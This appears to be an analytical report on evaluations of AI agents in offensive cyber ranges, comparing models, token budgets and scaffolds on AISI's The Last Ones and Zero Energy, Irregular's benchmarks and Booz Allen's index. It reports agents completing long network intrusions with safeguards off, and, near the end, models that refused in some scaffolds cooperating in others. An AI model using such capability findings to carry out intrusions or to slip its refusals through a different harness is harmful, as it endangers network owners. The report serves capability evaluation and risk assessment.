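The best evidence that ARTEMIS helps mainly on long tasks is its comparison with CyAgent on two kinds of target. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench's CTF tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. Codex's score suggests that a better general agent would have closed more than half of that gap, even with a 20-minute run.

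The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, so no system had to evade a working defense.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's ranges allow many more attempts than a live network would. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts on four subnets, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Both ranges contain deliberate weaknesses.

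In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

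AISI then tested a newer version of the same model.

| Completed attempts | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not reported |

The rise from three to six could be chance, since each version had only ten attempts, but the newer version also completed a range that no model had completed before. AISI takes this as a sign that further training can noticeably change results even without a new model release.

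The progress on The Last Ones probably did not come from building a special scaffold for each new model. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple loop in their main experiments, and AISI's earlier cyber runs followed nearly the same protocol.

Token budgets were less uniform. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three slightly older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so the two oldest models had almost no chance of finishing, whatever their ability. It is fairer to compare them with newer models by the average number of steps completed at the same token count than by whether they finished.

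A later test of models with downloadable weights shows another limit of these scores. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the step counts can't show whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long attack. Adding a memory or a planner might help a model that lost track, but probably not one that lacked the skill. Running GLM-5.2 on this range with and without one of these additions would help distinguish the two explanations, at about $46 per run.

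### What tokens and scaffolds add

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, measured how much a larger budget of tokens or turns helps. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per task and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

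Older models gained less from a larger budget. They often stopped making progress because they lost track of the state of the attack, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long periods. Developers built memories, replanners and task trees to address these problems. Models from around November 2025 onward kept making progress in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models themselves had become better at long tasks. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of the scaffold and the model.

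The scaffold in these tests also compacted the agent's record as it grew. The tests support the view that a reasoning model can do long tasks in a general loop, but the loop still has to manage memory.

AISI also looked at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as larger budgets let more succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. A scaffold that stopped those runs early could save money, as on XBOW.

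The AI Security Institute's (AISI) most direct evidence about scaffolds is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI staff spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions, command-line tool and architecture while keeping the model the same. The new version scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on a set of cyber tasks. It needed about 13% as many tokens as the original scaffold to reach a 25% success rate, a saving equivalent to almost three doublings of the token budget.

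The improved scaffold produced a real gain with the same model, but AISI compared it with an earlier scaffold and changed several parts at once. The gain could have come from better instructions and tools, with little contribution from the architecture. The agents also had only 2.5 million tokens per task, which favors an efficient scaffold. With 50 million, the older scaffold might have caught up on many tasks, though at a higher cost.

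In late 2024, the best outside scaffold had a success rate almost 40% higher than the best model in a basic loop on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. The gap had narrowed by AISI's most recent tests, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers hadn't yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

### Zero Energy

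AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberate route in.

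| Zero Energy | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions made the attack easier than a real one in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't apply to the public versions of the models. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2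 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

The jump from no successes to success in every completed run can be credited entirely to the models only if all three had the same scaffold and token budget. Thesis9 doesn't report the scaffold or budget for any of them, and it repeats AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The budget may have been larger than on The Last Ones, where a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, $429 would buy around 500 million tokens, but GPT-6 Astra may cost more per token.

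A difference in setup probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because Irregular also found a large improvement on different targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the most difficult group. Irregular doesn't describe its scaffold either.

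Irregular's results also suggest where the improvement lies:

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Individual network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Individual evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could do most of the individual network tasks but completed only about a quarter of its attempts at long scenarios. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that rate. This pattern fits a model that has become better at planning, adapting and recovering from errors, although the individual tasks also left less room for improvement. PentestGPT used a task tree for that work in 2023. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion, so it matters that Zero Energy had no human defenders. A security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack.

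The two Astra models also did some of the work that developers used to do by building a tool library. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, without internet access to download any. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. Incalmo's developers supplied ready-made attack procedures because the models of 2025 made too many errors carrying them out. A model that can write working tools during an attack needs such a library less, although ready-made tools would still save time.

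AISI didn't run a specialized hacking system on Zero Energy alongside these models, so nobody can calculate an architecture residual. A scaffold couldn't improve the Astra models' measured success rate on this range, since both solved it in every completed run. It could only make them faster or cheaper. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative, because any success with a specialized scaffold would show that the scaffold supplied something the model lacked.

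### Losing track between stages

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies that seems to conflict with those AISI results. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, sorted experiments from 2025 and 2026 by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access over time). They found that agents often manage the individual stages but lose track of passwords, sessions and routes when moving from one to the next.

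In the studies, this failure took several forms. Some agents relied on outdated information or attached a password to the wrong account or machine. Others took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, then passed the mistake on to other agents. The reviewers blame most failures to move between machines on an outdated picture of the network. These findings support keeping a structured record outside the model, provided the software also updates and checks it, since a database that presents an expired password as valid could make matters worse.

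But these findings may not apply to the newest models. The two results Markovic singles out are both from 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones. One is a 31% success rate for complete attacks in PentestEval, which matches the score of the automated version of PentestGPT, a scaffold designed in 2023. The other is Incalmo's success on 37 of 40 networks, where its database and fixed procedures did much of the bookkeeping for Claude Sonnet 4. A review that pools two years of experiments will include many models and homemade scaffolds, and some of those scaffolds discarded information their agents had gathered.

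The review and the Zero Energy results can both be right. An agent that completes a 15-hour attack must have kept the essential facts or found them again. AISI's success counts don't show which it did, and finding facts again would show up only as extra time and cost. Logs of how often GPT-6.2 Astra repeated a search or tried an expired password would show whether keeping better records could shorten its runs.

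Some of the reviewers' recommendations would remain useful even if a model never forgot anything. Before an agent uses a password it has found, they want the system to record where the password came from, who owns it and which machines the agent may try it on. They also want the system to check the effects of each action independently and restore every file, permission or setting the agent changed. A penetration-testing company's client, unlike an attacker, needs the password records to know what happened on its network, so the company might have good reason to keep a scaffold part that adds nothing to the agent's success rate.

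### The model or the whole system

The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models alone understates the danger. The firm writes that the "real unit of cyber risk" is increasingly the whole system, meaning the model and its scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy.

Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a Windows network with Active Directory. Each model had its own attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no tool menu or supporting software. The firm scored the attacks from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for a false claim of success. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs and one for progress through an intrusion. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80. In the original results, it was the only model to complete the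 whole attack without being given a password. An addendum with newer models has since revised the rankings.

Booz Allen's main evidence about scaffolds comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked 15th with an index of 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Sonnet 5 rivaled Mythos when the firm added an attack scaffold, and describes this as software closing a gap of 67 points.

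The arithmetic doesn't support such a precise figure. Sonnet 5's index of 13 means its two scores added up to about 26, so its vulnerability score was at most about 26. Even if the scaffold had raised its intrusion score to 100, the index would have reached only about 63 unless the vulnerability score also rose. Sonnet 5 may have rivaled Mythos at breaking into the network without matching it on the whole index.

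The starting point was also very bare. Deng and colleagues' research system outscored a shell-only agent on XBOW by 31 points, but it outscored Codex by only three to five. Sonnet 5 might also have improved considerably in an ordinary coding agent. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain required a specialized attack scaffold.

Even so, the result fits the pattern of a scaffold compensating for a model's weaknesses. A weaker model with a scaffold came close to a stronger model without one, much as a fixed attack tree brought a small Llama model close to GPT-4. The Next Web gives no result for Mythos with the same scaffold. A small gain would suggest that the scaffold mostly replaces abilities Mythos already has, while a large gain would suggest that it supplies something even the strongest model lacks.

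Booz Allen's argument holds for risk assessment in either case, because an attacker can choose whichever combination of model and software works best. Whether safeguards work also depends on the combination. In the firm's tests, one model refused a task that a version tuned for security work carried out, and in the university study, models that refused in some scaffolds cooperated in ARTEMIS. But the argument doesn't show that specialized scaffolds are necessary, since a strong model in a plain loop is also a complete system. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks.
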